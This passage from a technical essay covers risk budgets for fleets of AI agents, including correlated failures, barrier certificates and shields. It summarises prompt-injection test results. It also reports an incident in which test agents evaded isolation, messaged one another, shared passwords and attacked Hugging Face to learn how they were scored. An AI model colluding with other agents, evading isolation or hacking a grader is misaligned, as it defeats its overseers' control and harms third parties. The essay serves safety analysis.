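Copying leaves 0.1% unused. Dividing this equally between the other two steps saves about four hours. The method then stops because no step has unused risk, but the company can still save time by moving risk from redirecting to deletion. Moving 0.15% adds about 2.6 hours to redirecting and saves about 6.4 on deletion. At the best allocation, a small amount of extra risk would save the same time at either step, so moving more would not save any time overall.

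Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, object that this kind of method takes a lot of computation because it solves a planning problem inside an allocation problem. They add that it still wastes budget on clustered violations because it relies on the union bound. Even so, they describe a later planning method that descended from it, uses the same bound, and was applied by engineers to robotic space exploration.

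For AI agents, the larger difficulty is that nobody knows how precautions change the risk of each action, especially at failure rates near 10^-12. The operator may still know which actions cannot do lasting harm. If a permission system limits irreversible effects to one action in a thousand, the other actions need no share of the risk budget, and each dangerous action can have a failure rate of up to 9 × 10^-10 instead of 9 × 10^-13.

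### Deployments with no end date

If nobody knows when a deployment will end, there is no n to divide by. The operator can instead use shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The squares of the whole numbers provide a convenient schedule, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. Period t therefore receives

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

and all the shares together add up to δ, even if the agents run forever. With δ = 1% and daily periods, day 1 receives 0.61% and day 365 about 4.6 × 10^-8.

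This schedule spends 92% of the budget in the first week. From day 26 on, it is stricter than equal shares for a three-year deployment. A schedule that falls more slowly leaves more for later, for example one in which the shares are proportional to 1/t^1.1:

| Day | Equal shares over three years | Shares proportional to 1/t² | Shares proportional to 1/t^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 × 10^-6 | 6.1 × 10^-3 | 9.4 × 10^-4 |
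| 30 | 9.1 × 10^-6 | 6.8 × 10^-6 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| 365 | 9.1 × 10^-6 | 4.6 × 10^-8 | 1.4 × 10^-6 |
| 1,095 | 9.1 × 10^-6 | 5.1 × 10^-9 | 4.3 × 10^-7 |

The slower schedule still has 47% of its budget left after three years. But under any schedule, the shares must eventually shrink. If they never increase, the first t shares are each at least δ_t and add up to at most δ, so δ_t cannot exceed δ/t. The operator can also use longer periods. With yearly periods and the 1/t² schedule, the first year receives 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the third 0.07%, and the operator can spread each amount evenly over its year.

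A system whose actions each carry the same probability of failure can stay within a falling limit only by taking fewer and fewer actions. Suppose every action fails with probability 9.1 × 10^-13, the rate that exactly fits the three-year budget. Under the daily 1/t² schedule, the fleet could take about 50,000 actions on day 365, which is a day's work for five agents. On day 1,095 it could take about 5,600, or roughly half a day's work for one agent.

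The limit is easier to meet if the risk comes from a flaw that was present from the start. In the earlier example of a single agent with a 1% chance of a flaw, the probability that the first failure comes on a given day is 0.63% for day 1, 0.23% for day 2 and 0.09% for day 3, and it keeps shrinking by the same factor. The total never exceeds 1%, so the agent stays within the lifetime budget, but it still breaks the 1/t² schedule on each of the first three days, when the limits are 0.61%, 0.15% and 0.07%.

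The hazard might also fall because the agents run out of unfamiliar situations, or because the operator keeps removing dangerous permissions. In either case, somebody has to show that the hazard will keep falling and not level off above zero. New tools, model updates and changing websites all tend to raise the hazard.

### The renewal mistake

Many automated planners use *model predictive control*. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. Suppose an agent system works this way and makes a new plan every day, with a risk of at most 1% over the next 30 days. If each plan uses the full 1% and spreads it evenly, the daily risk is about 0.034%. Every plan meets the 30-day limit, but the chance of failure over three years is about 31%.

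The worst case is higher than 31%. The agent could make a plan that puts the entire 1% risk on the first day, followed by 29 days with no risk. If it carried out only the first day and then made another plan of the same kind each day, it would take a 1% risk every day, and its chance of failing within three years would be 99.998%.

The terminology makes this mistake easy to miss. Wang and Gros (2022) point out that engineers use *joint chance constraint* for three different things: a limit on the total risk at one time step, over the planning horizon, or over the whole mission. A controller can satisfy a joint constraint every time it replans without guaranteeing any limit on the risk over the whole mission.

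### Carrying the remaining safety forward

Wang and Gros (2021) propose a way to replan without renewing the budget. It uses the *remaining* mission-wide probability of safety, the probability of getting from the present state to the end of the mission without a failure.

Suppose a deployment lasts two months. In the first month, the agents have a 0.4% chance of causing an irreversible failure. If they don't cause one, there is a 2% chance that the backup system has broken by the end of the month. In the second month, the risk of an irreversible failure is 0.4% with working backups and 10% without them.

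| Situation after one month | Probability | Remaining probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No failure, backups work | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| No failure, backups broken | 2.0% | 90% |
| Failure | 0.4% | 0 |

The average of the remaining probabilities, weighted by the chance of each situation, is 99.0%, the same as the probability of safety at the start. Wang and Gros prove that this equality holds for any plan and at any time, as long as failed missions count as zero. The remaining probability rises in some histories and falls in others, but its average stays the same if the plan is fixed.

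This is why surviving a risky period does not make room for more risk later. After a good first month, the remaining risk is only 0.4%, and the operator might want to raise it back to 1%, for example by giving the agents more permissions. If the operator does this whenever the backups work, the total risk measured from the start rises to 1.6%. The 99.6% chance of avoiding failure after a good first month is higher than the original 99.0% only because it leaves out the deployments that failed or lost their backups.

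A lifetime risk budget counts past risk against future choices, even though a danger that did no harm can no longer hurt anybody. An operator without such a budget, who considers each new month worth a 1% risk, could reasonably carry on. But if the operator told its customers at the start that the risk over the whole deployment was 1%, accepting 1% every month breaks that promise, and the people who accepted the original 1% should decide whether to accept more.

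Model updates raise the same issue. An operator may launch agents with a 1% chance of a shared flaw and, after a few days without failures, become nearly certain that the flaw does not exist. An update that adds a new 1% chance of a flaw would still raise the total to about 2%.

Wang and Gros turn the conservation result into a rule for replanning. At update k, the controller calculates how safe the old plan would be from the present state to the end of the mission. It may adopt a new plan only if the new plan is at least γ_k times as safe, where γ_k is a factor of at most one. If the first plan had a mission-wide probability of safety of S_0, the probability for the whole sequence of plans is at least

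S_0 × γ_1 × γ_2 × … × γ_(N−1)

The operator fixes this product in advance so that it equals the required S. For example, if the requirement is 99% and the first plan is 99.5% safe, half a percentage point is left for later changes. If this is divided equally among 1,094 daily updates, each one can lower the remaining probability of safety by about 4.6 parts in a million. Monthly updates could each lower it by 1.4 parts in 10,000.

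The controller can always satisfy this rule by keeping the old plan. A rule requiring 99% safety from every state would sometimes be impossible to meet, for example after the backups had broken. Wang and Gros's rule would let the operator continue even then with a 10% risk, because the original 99% already included the chance that the backups would break. Their guarantee is about the share of missions that succeed in the long run, so an operator with a single fleet and broken backups would probably want a further rule about when to stop.

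The rule also requires each plan to extend to the end of the mission. Wang and Gros leave shorter planning horizons to future work, and they demonstrate the rule on linear systems with random disturbances. To apply it to the thousand agents, the operator would need a model that predicts how safe a policy will be over the rest of the three years. Comparing plans by independent simulation would take more than 200 million simulated deployments per plan to reduce the standard error to the 4.6 parts in a million that a daily update allows.

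With a good model, the controller can calculate the chance of staying safe to the end by working backwards. It first finds the chance of getting safely through the last step from each possible state. For the step before, it averages these chances over the states that step might lead to, counting unsafe states as zero, and it repeats this back to the present.

Finding the best plan within a mission-wide limit is harder. Wang and Gros's 2022 paper shows that the usual method of planning backward from the last step works if failure carries a fixed penalty. But someone has to choose that penalty, and setting it too low leads to too much risk, while setting it too high makes the system overcautious. A limit on the total probability can't be split into separate penalties for each step, because the steps depend on one another. The exact solution adds a function to the description of the system's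 state, which makes the computation much more demanding. The paper's case study has a single dimension.

An operator without a model of the whole deployment can use a simpler method and budget risk one day at a time. Before each day begins, the operator sets an upper limit on that day's risk, given everything that has happened so far, and subtracts it from the remaining budget. The agents stop when the next day's limit is more than what remains. The limits may depend on earlier events in any way. The lifetime failure probability equals the expected sum of the daily risks up to the first failure, and since that sum never exceeds 1%, neither does the probability. A day of normal operation uses up its full limit even if nothing goes wrong, while a day with the agents switched off leaves the budget unchanged.

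### Running budgets for AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. *CENTRY* sets separate risk limits for an AI system's training data, hardware and model. It divides the total allowed probability of exceeding any of these limits, δ, equally among the three sources and over the next T steps, so each source gets δ/(3T) at each step. The paper acknowledges that equal shares may be inefficient. An event that pushed all three sources over their limits would also count against the budget three times.

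The system must estimate the probability of each violation and keep that estimate below the share, with a margin for error. The error can therefore be no larger than δ/(3T). For daily steps over three years and a δ of 1%, that limit is about three in a million. By the 3/n rule, it would take about a million days (2,700 years) without a violation to show that violations are this rare. The system also has to infer the three risks from the AI's behaviour, because it cannot observe them directly.

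CENTRY's δ limits the chance that a *risk*, defined as expected harm, exceeds a set level. Even with perfect estimates, it would not be a lifetime failure probability, because it does not limit the chance that harm occurs. If the level were one lost record a day, a system could stay within it every day and still be expected to lose 1,095 records over three years. δ also covers only the next T steps, so treating it as a lifetime limit would be the renewal mistake.

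CENTRY also has a theorem that, under unlimited operation, the amount by which the risks exceed their limits shrinks to zero if certain errors in regulating the system have a finite sum. Smaller and smaller violations could still continue forever, and according to the paper, the sum is not generally finite for systems in a changing world. The evidence so far is mathematical, with no reported tests on large AI systems or standard benchmarks. The only worked example, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medication, uses invented numbers, and most of the estimated probabilities are a few percent.

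The second proposal has more experimental support but doesn't measure its budget in probabilities. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian et al., 2026) gives an agent a budget of 20 points for a whole task. Each action uses up points according to fixed rules and a language model's assessment of the danger. Before each action, the system samples 200 possible outputs, scores them and averages the highest 5% or so of the scores. If this average is below the remaining budget, the agent may proceed. If it exactly equals the remaining budget, the agent may take the action but must then stop. If it is higher, the system rejects the action and looks for an alternative. After several failed attempts, it gives a safe standard response and ends the task.

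The rules assign high point values to dangerous actions. Before the language model's adjustment, an irreversible action in the most dangerous class counts for at least 26 points, which exceeds the budget. An irreversible action in the class below counts for at least 13, so the agent can take one but not two. Harmless actions also add up. Reading a file counts for about 0.4 points, so 50 reads would use up the whole budget, even though they might carry no risk of irreversible harm.

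Pan and colleagues tested the method against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on one benchmark, averaged over four models.

| Attack | No defence | With the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's request | 77% | 45% |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 49% | 30% |
| Hidden trigger planted in the agent's planning examples | 85% | 35% |

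The running total seems to matter, because when Pan and colleagues removed the budget constraint but kept the rest of the method, the success rate of the first kind of attack on GPT-5.2 rose from 48% to 81%. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the full method reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 48% to 4% without making the agent less useful. The method also wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky.

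These results are good evidence that a shared budget can reduce common attacks, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. On AgentDojo, 1.4% of attacks on GPT-5.2 still succeeded. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, an agent facing 50 of them would have about an even chance of falling for at least one.

The sampling step has a similar limit. A set of 200 samples has a 99.98% chance of missing a harmful output whose probability is one in a million, and the estimated cost is then the same as if that output were impossible. By the 3/n rule, 200 harmless samples exclude only probabilities above about 1.5%. The weighting is meant to emphasise the worst outcomes, but it helps little because the highest weight within the worst 5% is only about 5% larger than the lowest.

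The check would limit the lifetime failure probability if each action's cost were a reliable upper limit on its hazard and the budget were 0.01 for the whole deployment. But Pan and colleagues' budget covers a single task and resets for the next. Even if it kept the risk of each task to one in a million, a thousand agents each completing 100 tasks a day could cause about 110 failures in three years.

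## Dividing the budget among copies

Risk adds up over copies as well as over time. Dividing the 1% budget equally among the 1,000 agents allows each one a 10^-5 chance of causing irreversible harm in three years. By the union bound, the fleet's total risk is then at most 1%, however the failures depend on one another. But if the operator knows only that each copy's risk is 10^-5, the fleet's risk could be anywhere from 10^-5 to 1%, and anywhere from one to a thousand copies could fail together.

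### One rate per copy, three different fleets

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has exactly a 10^-5 chance of failing over the period. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^1000, or about 1%, and when there is a failure, it usually affects only one copy. If all the copies share one flaw and fail together, the chance of any failure is only 10^-5, but then all 1,000 fail. Mixed cases, such as when half of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause, lie in between.

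| Case | Chance that any copy fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | 1% | Practically zero | 0.01 |
| Half of each copy's risk is shared | 0.5% | 5 × 10^-6 | 0.01 |
| All copies fail together | 0.001% | 10^-5 | 0.01 |

The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 10^-5 in all three cases.

The right figure to limit depends on the harm. If one copy publishes the company's secret key, a second copy publishing it adds almost no harm, so the operator should limit the chance of any failure. If each failure costs a different customer their records, the losses add up, and the expected number of failures is a better guide. Some harms are far worse when they happen together. If the copies run the admissions systems of 1,000 hospitals, patients can go elsewhere when one system fails, but not when they all do. The 1% lifetime budget doesn't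 address that danger, because a fleet whose copies all fail together has a chance of failure 1,000 times smaller than the budget allows. The operator would need a separate limit on mass failure.

### The common-cause model

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, such as two pumps that depend on one power supply. Their *beta-factor model* assigns a fraction β of each part's failure probability to causes that disable all the parts at once, and treats the rest as independent. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply it to language-model agents. If each copy fails with probability q, the shared part c and the separate part s are

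c = βq and s = (q − c)/(1 − c)

The division by 1 − c ensures that each copy's total failure probability is still q. For n copies,

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^n

The mixed case in the table has β = 0.5. With β = 0.95, the chance of any failure among the 1,000 copies would drop to about 0.05%.

A high β lowers the chance that anything fails, but it also makes copies poor checks on one another. Suppose three copies vote on whether an action is safe, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With β = 0.1 this rises to 0.12%, and with β = 0.95 to 0.95%, hardly better than one copy. More voters would not help much, because a shared cause of this kind sets a minimum failure rate that no number of copies can lower. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also shows this.

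The shared fraction matters less if the voters differ a lot in quality. Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings. Raising the shared fraction from zero to one increased their upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The best model rarely failed, and most of the calculated risk came from the two weaker models outvoting it.

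Copies with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) share any flaw in those weights, but they read different files and meet different users. β therefore depends on the flaw and on the length of the deployment. A flaw that causes one failure in 10,000 actions would make nearly all of the thousand agents fail within two weeks. The one-in-a-billion flaw from the earlier example would make only about 11 of them fail in three years. The beta-factor model cannot represent the rarer flaw well, because in that model a shared cause makes either every copy fail or none.

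### How often language models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for copies. It reports 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents were instances of the same 24-billion-parameter model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If the two failed equally often, that corresponds to a β of about 0.95. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

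This probably overstates β for the fleet. Both agents worked on the same mission, so a hard mission could make both fail, and the second agent received the first one's work. The fleet's thousand agents mostly do different jobs.

Copies also make the same mistakes when they only observe. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model watched the same teammate in games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and tried to infer what the teammate was thinking. For Claude models, all three copies were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5 times. Seeing the same transcript explained only part of this excess.

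Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on the other, run by Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

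These percentages leave out how often both models were wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that includes it. They tested 38 models on ten groups of benchmarks, asking each question five times, and scored each pair's shared wrong answers on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance. They also measured how differently the models write, by how much better two models' texts compress together than separately. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

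Pairwise correlations are also not enough to predict how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with a single correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted only 2.3%.

The gap can be much larger for rare failures. Consider two fleets of 1,000 copies in which each copy fails with probability 10^-5 and any two copies both fail with probability about 10^-6. In the first fleet, a shared cause brings down every copy with probability 10^-6, and the remaining failures are independent. In the second, all failures come from a bad software update, which has a 10^-4 chance of occurring and gives each copy a 10% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is 0.9% in the first fleet and 0.01% in the second,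 where a bad update would bring down about 100 copies.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when the model of dependence is wrong, more data can shrink the confidence interval around the wrong value until it excludes the true one. They instead measure how often groups of agents succeed together and calculate the worst reliability that fits the measurements. For a chain of four agents, going from ten such measurements to fourteen raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. This method is useful for agents that often fail, but an operator cannot measure joint failures that are too rare to observe. For the thousand agents, the union bound is safer than any estimate of β.

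### Shares, accounts and caps

The operator still has to decide how the copies use up the 1%, and what happens when the fleet changes.

With fixed shares, each copy may take a total risk of 10^-5, regardless of what the other copies do. If the operator adds 1,000 copies halfway through the three years, giving each a new share of 10^-5 would raise the total to 2%. To stay within 1%, the operator must divide the remaining 0.5% among 2,000 copies, which leaves each with 2.5 × 10^-6, half of what an original copy had left. If a copy is retired early, its replacement can use the rest of its share. An updated copy also continues with what is left of its old share, because running without a failure does not cancel the risk already taken.

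Fixed shares work poorly for flaws that all copies have in common. A 0.5% chance of a flaw that would make every copy fail gives each copy 500 times its permitted risk, although it adds only 0.5 percentage points to the fleet's risk. The operator can avoid counting the flaw 1,000 times by dividing the budget into a common part and individual shares, as the beta-factor model divides risk. For example, 0.5% could cover flaws common to all copies, and each copy could have 5 × 10^-6 for everything else. The total is still at most 1% by the union bound. More copies of the same model would then need only individual shares, while an update that might introduce a new flaw would use some of the common part, once for the whole fleet.

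A central account holds the entire budget, and a copy must withdraw an upper bound on each action's risk before taking it. A copy that only reads files then leaves more for one that makes payments. Adding copies does not increase the total budget, but it runs out sooner. If the fleet doubled halfway through the deployment, the remaining half of the budget would last nine months instead of eighteen. Retired copies stop withdrawing. After an update, the operator has to recalculate the risk bound for each action, without refilling the account. The account must also record each withdrawal before the action starts, or two copies could use the same remaining part of the budget. A single busy copy could use up the whole budget unless it has its own limit.

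A cap on the fleet's total number of actions is simpler still. The operator allows 1.1 × 10^10 actions and stops the fleet when the count reaches that number. Adding copies uses up the actions sooner, and when a copy is retired, the others can use the actions it didn't take. But the cap is only as reliable as the failure rate used to set it. If an update doubles the upper limit on that rate, the operator must halve the number of actions left. Counting actions also won't show whether the agents have moved from drafting emails to deleting accounts. For harms that are worst when many copies fail at once, the operator could also cap the number of copies running the same version at any one time.

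None of these methods covers copies that belong to someone else. If five developers each have a 1% budget for the same kind of harm, the total risk could be as high as 5%, and it would be 4.9% if their failures were independent. If all five systems shared a flaw, the chance of any failure could be close to 1%, but all five would fail together. Kim and colleagues found that systems from different companies make some of the same errors, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

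A regulator could give each developer a fixed share of one public budget, but a new developer would have to wait until the others gave up part of their shares. Letting all developers draw on the budget freely would admit newcomers at once, but it would favour those who use it first and those who underestimate the risk of their own actions. A shared cap on the number of actions would be easier to audit, but it would treat a careful developer's actions the same as a careless one's. Updates and retirements would work as they do within one fleet, provided the regulator knows about them.

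### When copies influence one another

All of these methods need a failure probability for each copy. An operator cannot get this probability by testing copies one at a time if the copies can affect one another in deployment.

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the test was scored.

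A common cause is part of the explanation. About 95% of the attacking agents ran the same internal research model, according to Redwood Research's edition of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026). Many of the agents also faced the same kind of problem. OpenAI found that 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Identical models given tasks they couldn't solve might have misbehaved in similar ways without any contact.

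But the messages made a difference too. One agent posted working Hugging Face passwords for the others to use. When an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%, by Redwood Research's count. OpenAI lists messages that diverted other agents from their goals as one of three factors behind the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary copies, because most agents on the board had already gone looking for a way to cheat.

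Messages from other copies are part of the history that determines a step's hazard. Suppose each of 1,000 copies, tested alone, has a 10^-5 chance of causing irreversible harm. Each also has a 10^-5 chance of posting a dangerous suggestion, which does no damage if nobody reads it. When the copies run as a fleet, every other copy reads the suggestion and has a 1% chance of acting on it, which causes irreversible harm. The chance that a suggestion appears is about 1%, and if one does, some copy will almost certainly act on it. The chance of at least one failure in the fleet is therefore about 2% instead of 1%, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Tests on single copies would miss all of the added risk.

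If the influence starts only after the first irreversible failure, it cannot change the chance of ever having one, but it can change how many follow. If each failing copy causes 0.9 others to fail on average, one failure in a large fleet leads to an average of about ten in total.

The union bound still holds when copies influence one another, but each probability in the sum must be the chance that a copy fails while running in the fleet. To measure these probabilities without assumptions about how influence spreads, the operator has to treat a run of the whole fleet as a single trial. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 three-year runs without a failure. The operator could save time by running several fleets in parallel, but testing isolated copies, however many, could not replace these runs.

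## Choosing policies that bound the chance of ever failing

Operators won't run the whole fleet 300 times to measure its risk, so to limit the lifetime failure probability they have to prove a bound from a model of how the agents' situation changes from step to step. They can add up a risk for every step, but the sum keeps growing. Another method can keep the total small forever, even if every step may bring the system closer to failure.

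### A danger score that never rises on average

The method needs a function V that gives every possible situation x a score. V must never be negative, and it must be at least 1 in every situation that counts as a failure. In all other situations, the expected score after the next step must be no higher than the present score:

E[V(next situation)] ≤ V(x)

The probability that a system starting in situation x ever fails is then at most V(x). The score is a supermartingale until the first failure, and control engineers call V a *barrier certificate*. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) treat this as the most basic certificate of its kind in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*.

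To prove the bound, freeze the score at the first failure. The frozen score still never rises in expectation, so its expected value after n steps is at most V(x). It is at least 1 if the system has failed by then and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also at least the probability of failure. Therefore

P(failure within n steps) ≤ V(x)

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the same limit holds for the probability of ever failing.

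Suppose a company loses its records for good if it ever runs out of intact backups. At each step, the number of backups rises by one with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3. Let V(m) = 2^-m, where m is the number of backups. With no backups left, V is 1, and from any other m its expected next value is

(2/3) × 2^-(m+1) + (1/3) × 2^-(m−1) = 2^-m

V therefore meets the conditions, so a company that starts with 20 backups has a chance of at most 2^-20, or about one in a million, of ever running out. The bound is exact in this example. If each of the thousand agents looked after its own set of 20 backups, the fleet's total risk would be at most 0.1%, a tenth of its budget, however long the agents ran.

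The risk stays small because the margin tends to grow. After 1,000 steps, the company has about 350 backups on average, and the chance that it first runs out after that point is below 10^-28. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses a similar exponential decrease in the chance of late failure to reduce a safety problem over unlimited time to one over a finite period.

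The number of backups needed depends heavily on the odds. With a 51% chance of gaining a backup and a 49% chance of losing one, the company would need 346 backups for the same one-in-a-million risk. At 50% each, it would eventually run out no matter how many it started with.

If there is also a one-in-a-million chance at every step that a fire destroys all the backups at once, the hazard never falls below one in a million, so the company is certain to lose its records eventually. Extra backups don't help, because the fire destroys them all, however many there are. There is also no longer a useful V, because V(x) can never be lower than the true probability of ever failing, so it would have to be at least 1 everywhere.

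### Certificates that weaken with time

A weaker condition still works in the presence of the fire. It lets the expected score rise by up to c at each step:

E[V(next situation)] ≤ V(x) + c

The probability of failure within n steps is then at most V(x) + cn. The score plus c times the number of steps remaining starts at V(x) + cn. This total never rises in expectation, because each step removes one c, which offsets any expected rise in the score, so the earlier proof applies.

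For the company, V(m) = 2^-m satisfies the weaker condition with c = 10^-6. The risk within 10,000 steps is at most 1.0001%, nearly all of it from fire. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses the weaker condition for finite periods, and according to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most existing work on verifying the safety of random systems does too. The reason, according to *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), is that the strict condition assumes a kind of stability, and a function that meets it may not exist.

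The weaker certificate lacks the main advantage of the strict one. To keep the fleet's risk within 1% over three years, c would have to be at most 9 × 10^-13 per action, the same as under the union bound. A compromise is to let the score rise at single steps but not over any stretch of k steps. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes this as a way to get guarantees over unlimited time.

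### Bounded and unbounded disturbances

Now suppose the company can store only 20 backups, rather than an unlimited number, and loses any beyond that. Even without fires, it will eventually run out of backups, because a long enough streak of bad luck is certain to occur. Starting from 20, this takes about 6.3 million steps on average. That is 630 days for one agent, but a thousand such agents would together average more than one failure a day.

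*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a general version of this for safe regions of limited size. A system has a positive chance of staying in such a region forever only if the region contains a smaller set that the system, once inside, has probability 1 of never leaving. The storage room has no such set, because the number of backups can fall to zero from any level between 1 and 20.

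Whether such a set exists often depends on the *disturbances*, the random pushes from outside the system. Suppose a drone must stay within ten metres of its path and returns to the centre after every gust of wind. If no gust can move it more than two metres, it will never leave the safe region. But if the gusts follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value, the drone will eventually leave, however good its controller is. When disturbances are unbounded, *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) therefore requires safety only over a finite period, and *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) considers the probability of staying within bounds only over a finite period.

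The operator may only need to bound the risk over a finite period. If the ten-metre limit is seven standard deviations of the gusts, a gust exceeds it with probability 2.6 × 10^-12, and the risk over 1.1 × 10^10 gusts is 2.8%. At eight standard deviations, the risk is about 0.001%. But these figures assume that the normal distribution holds even for gusts so rare that nobody has measured them.

AI agents can receive almost any text as input, so there is good reason to treat their disturbances as unbounded. The operator can still make some failures impossible by limiting what the agents can do. For example, an agent without the database password stays in the set of situations where the database is safe, whatever it reads.

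### Where would the certificate come from?

This question had already come up in the 2013 discussion of self-modifying AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argued that statistical testing was unsuitable for any self-modification that might cause a catastrophe. Steinhardt proposed a supermartingale as an alternative to Yudkowsky's proofs. It can keep the total risk low over extremely long periods because it balances every step towards failure with the chance of a step away from it.

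Benja Fallenstein, another participant, tried to make sense of this by imagining a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out if its share falls to zero. If its expected share never falls, its chance of surviving forever is at least its present share. In the terms used above, V is one minus the share. But Fallenstein thought this mostly restated everyone's goal, a positive chance of never failing, and that the supermartingale condition gave no method for achieving it.

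A result from Abate and colleagues supports Fallenstein. The true probability of ever failing, as a function of the present situation, always satisfies the conditions on V. A certificate therefore exists whenever the claim is true, but finding it can be as hard as the original problem. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can be important. He imagined a rule under which an AI system may take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by as much. The restatement also lets a person or a program check the condition one step at a time, without reasoning about an endless future.

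Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that testing could supply them only if later situations came from the same distribution as the tests, and that every change of context would break that assumption. He also did not see how anyone could establish a failure probability of 10^-100 without 10^100 trials. Steinhardt pointed out that far less data can establish some claims with that level of confidence, such as the claim that two averages differ by at most 0.01.

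In the backup example, suppose the company watches 2,200 steps and gains a backup in two thirds of them. It can then be 95% confident that the chance of a gain is at least 65%, which limits the risk of ever running out of backups to (0.35/0.65)^20, or about four in a million. To establish the same limit by counting failures, the company would need to watch about 700,000 complete runs without seeing one.

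But the calculation assumes that the odds never change and that backups disappear only one at a time. With a one-in-a-million fire risk per step, there is a 99.8% chance that no fire occurs in 2,200 steps. Yudkowsky said he would accept a statistical method from any source if its assumptions were true, and he expected that condition to be the problem, as it is in this example.

### Shields that carry a risk limit

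A computer can calculate the certificate for a system whose model is known and fairly small. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, and a *shield* restricts the agent's actions during and after training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

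For every state, the method first calculates a close upper limit on the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there. The agent keeps a *safety level*, the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that it may still accept. With each action, it chooses a new safety level for every state that might follow. The probability-weighted average of these levels must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the achievable risk in its state.

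Suppose the agent's safety level is 1%, and an action leads to a routine situation with probability 90% and a difficult one with probability 10%. The lowest achievable risks are 0.1% in the routine situation and 5% in the difficult one, which average 0.59% when weighted by probability. Because this is below 1%, the shield allows the action, and the agent can allocate the remaining 0.41 percentage points. It could raise its safety level to about 0.56% in the routine situation or to 9.1% in the difficult one.

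The safety level is a supermartingale, and it is 1 in every unsafe state because the achievable risk there is 1. So, by the earlier proof, the agent's chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial safety level. The rule resembles Wang and Gros's method of carrying the remaining safety forward, but here the agent learns how to allocate the risk while it learns its task.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in small simulated worlds, including grids with bombs or lava and a version of Pac-Man, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5% and episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps. The largest model had just over 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and testing and earned more reward than two standard methods for training agents under safety constraints. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the shortest route was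 too dangerous.

Many other methods limit a *discounted* cost, which counts later failures less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at step 1,000 counts for only 0.004% of an immediate one, so a system certain to fail then would look almost perfectly safe. *ProSh* (2025), a shield that learns its cost estimates instead of calculating them from a known model, guarantees a limit on discounted cost.

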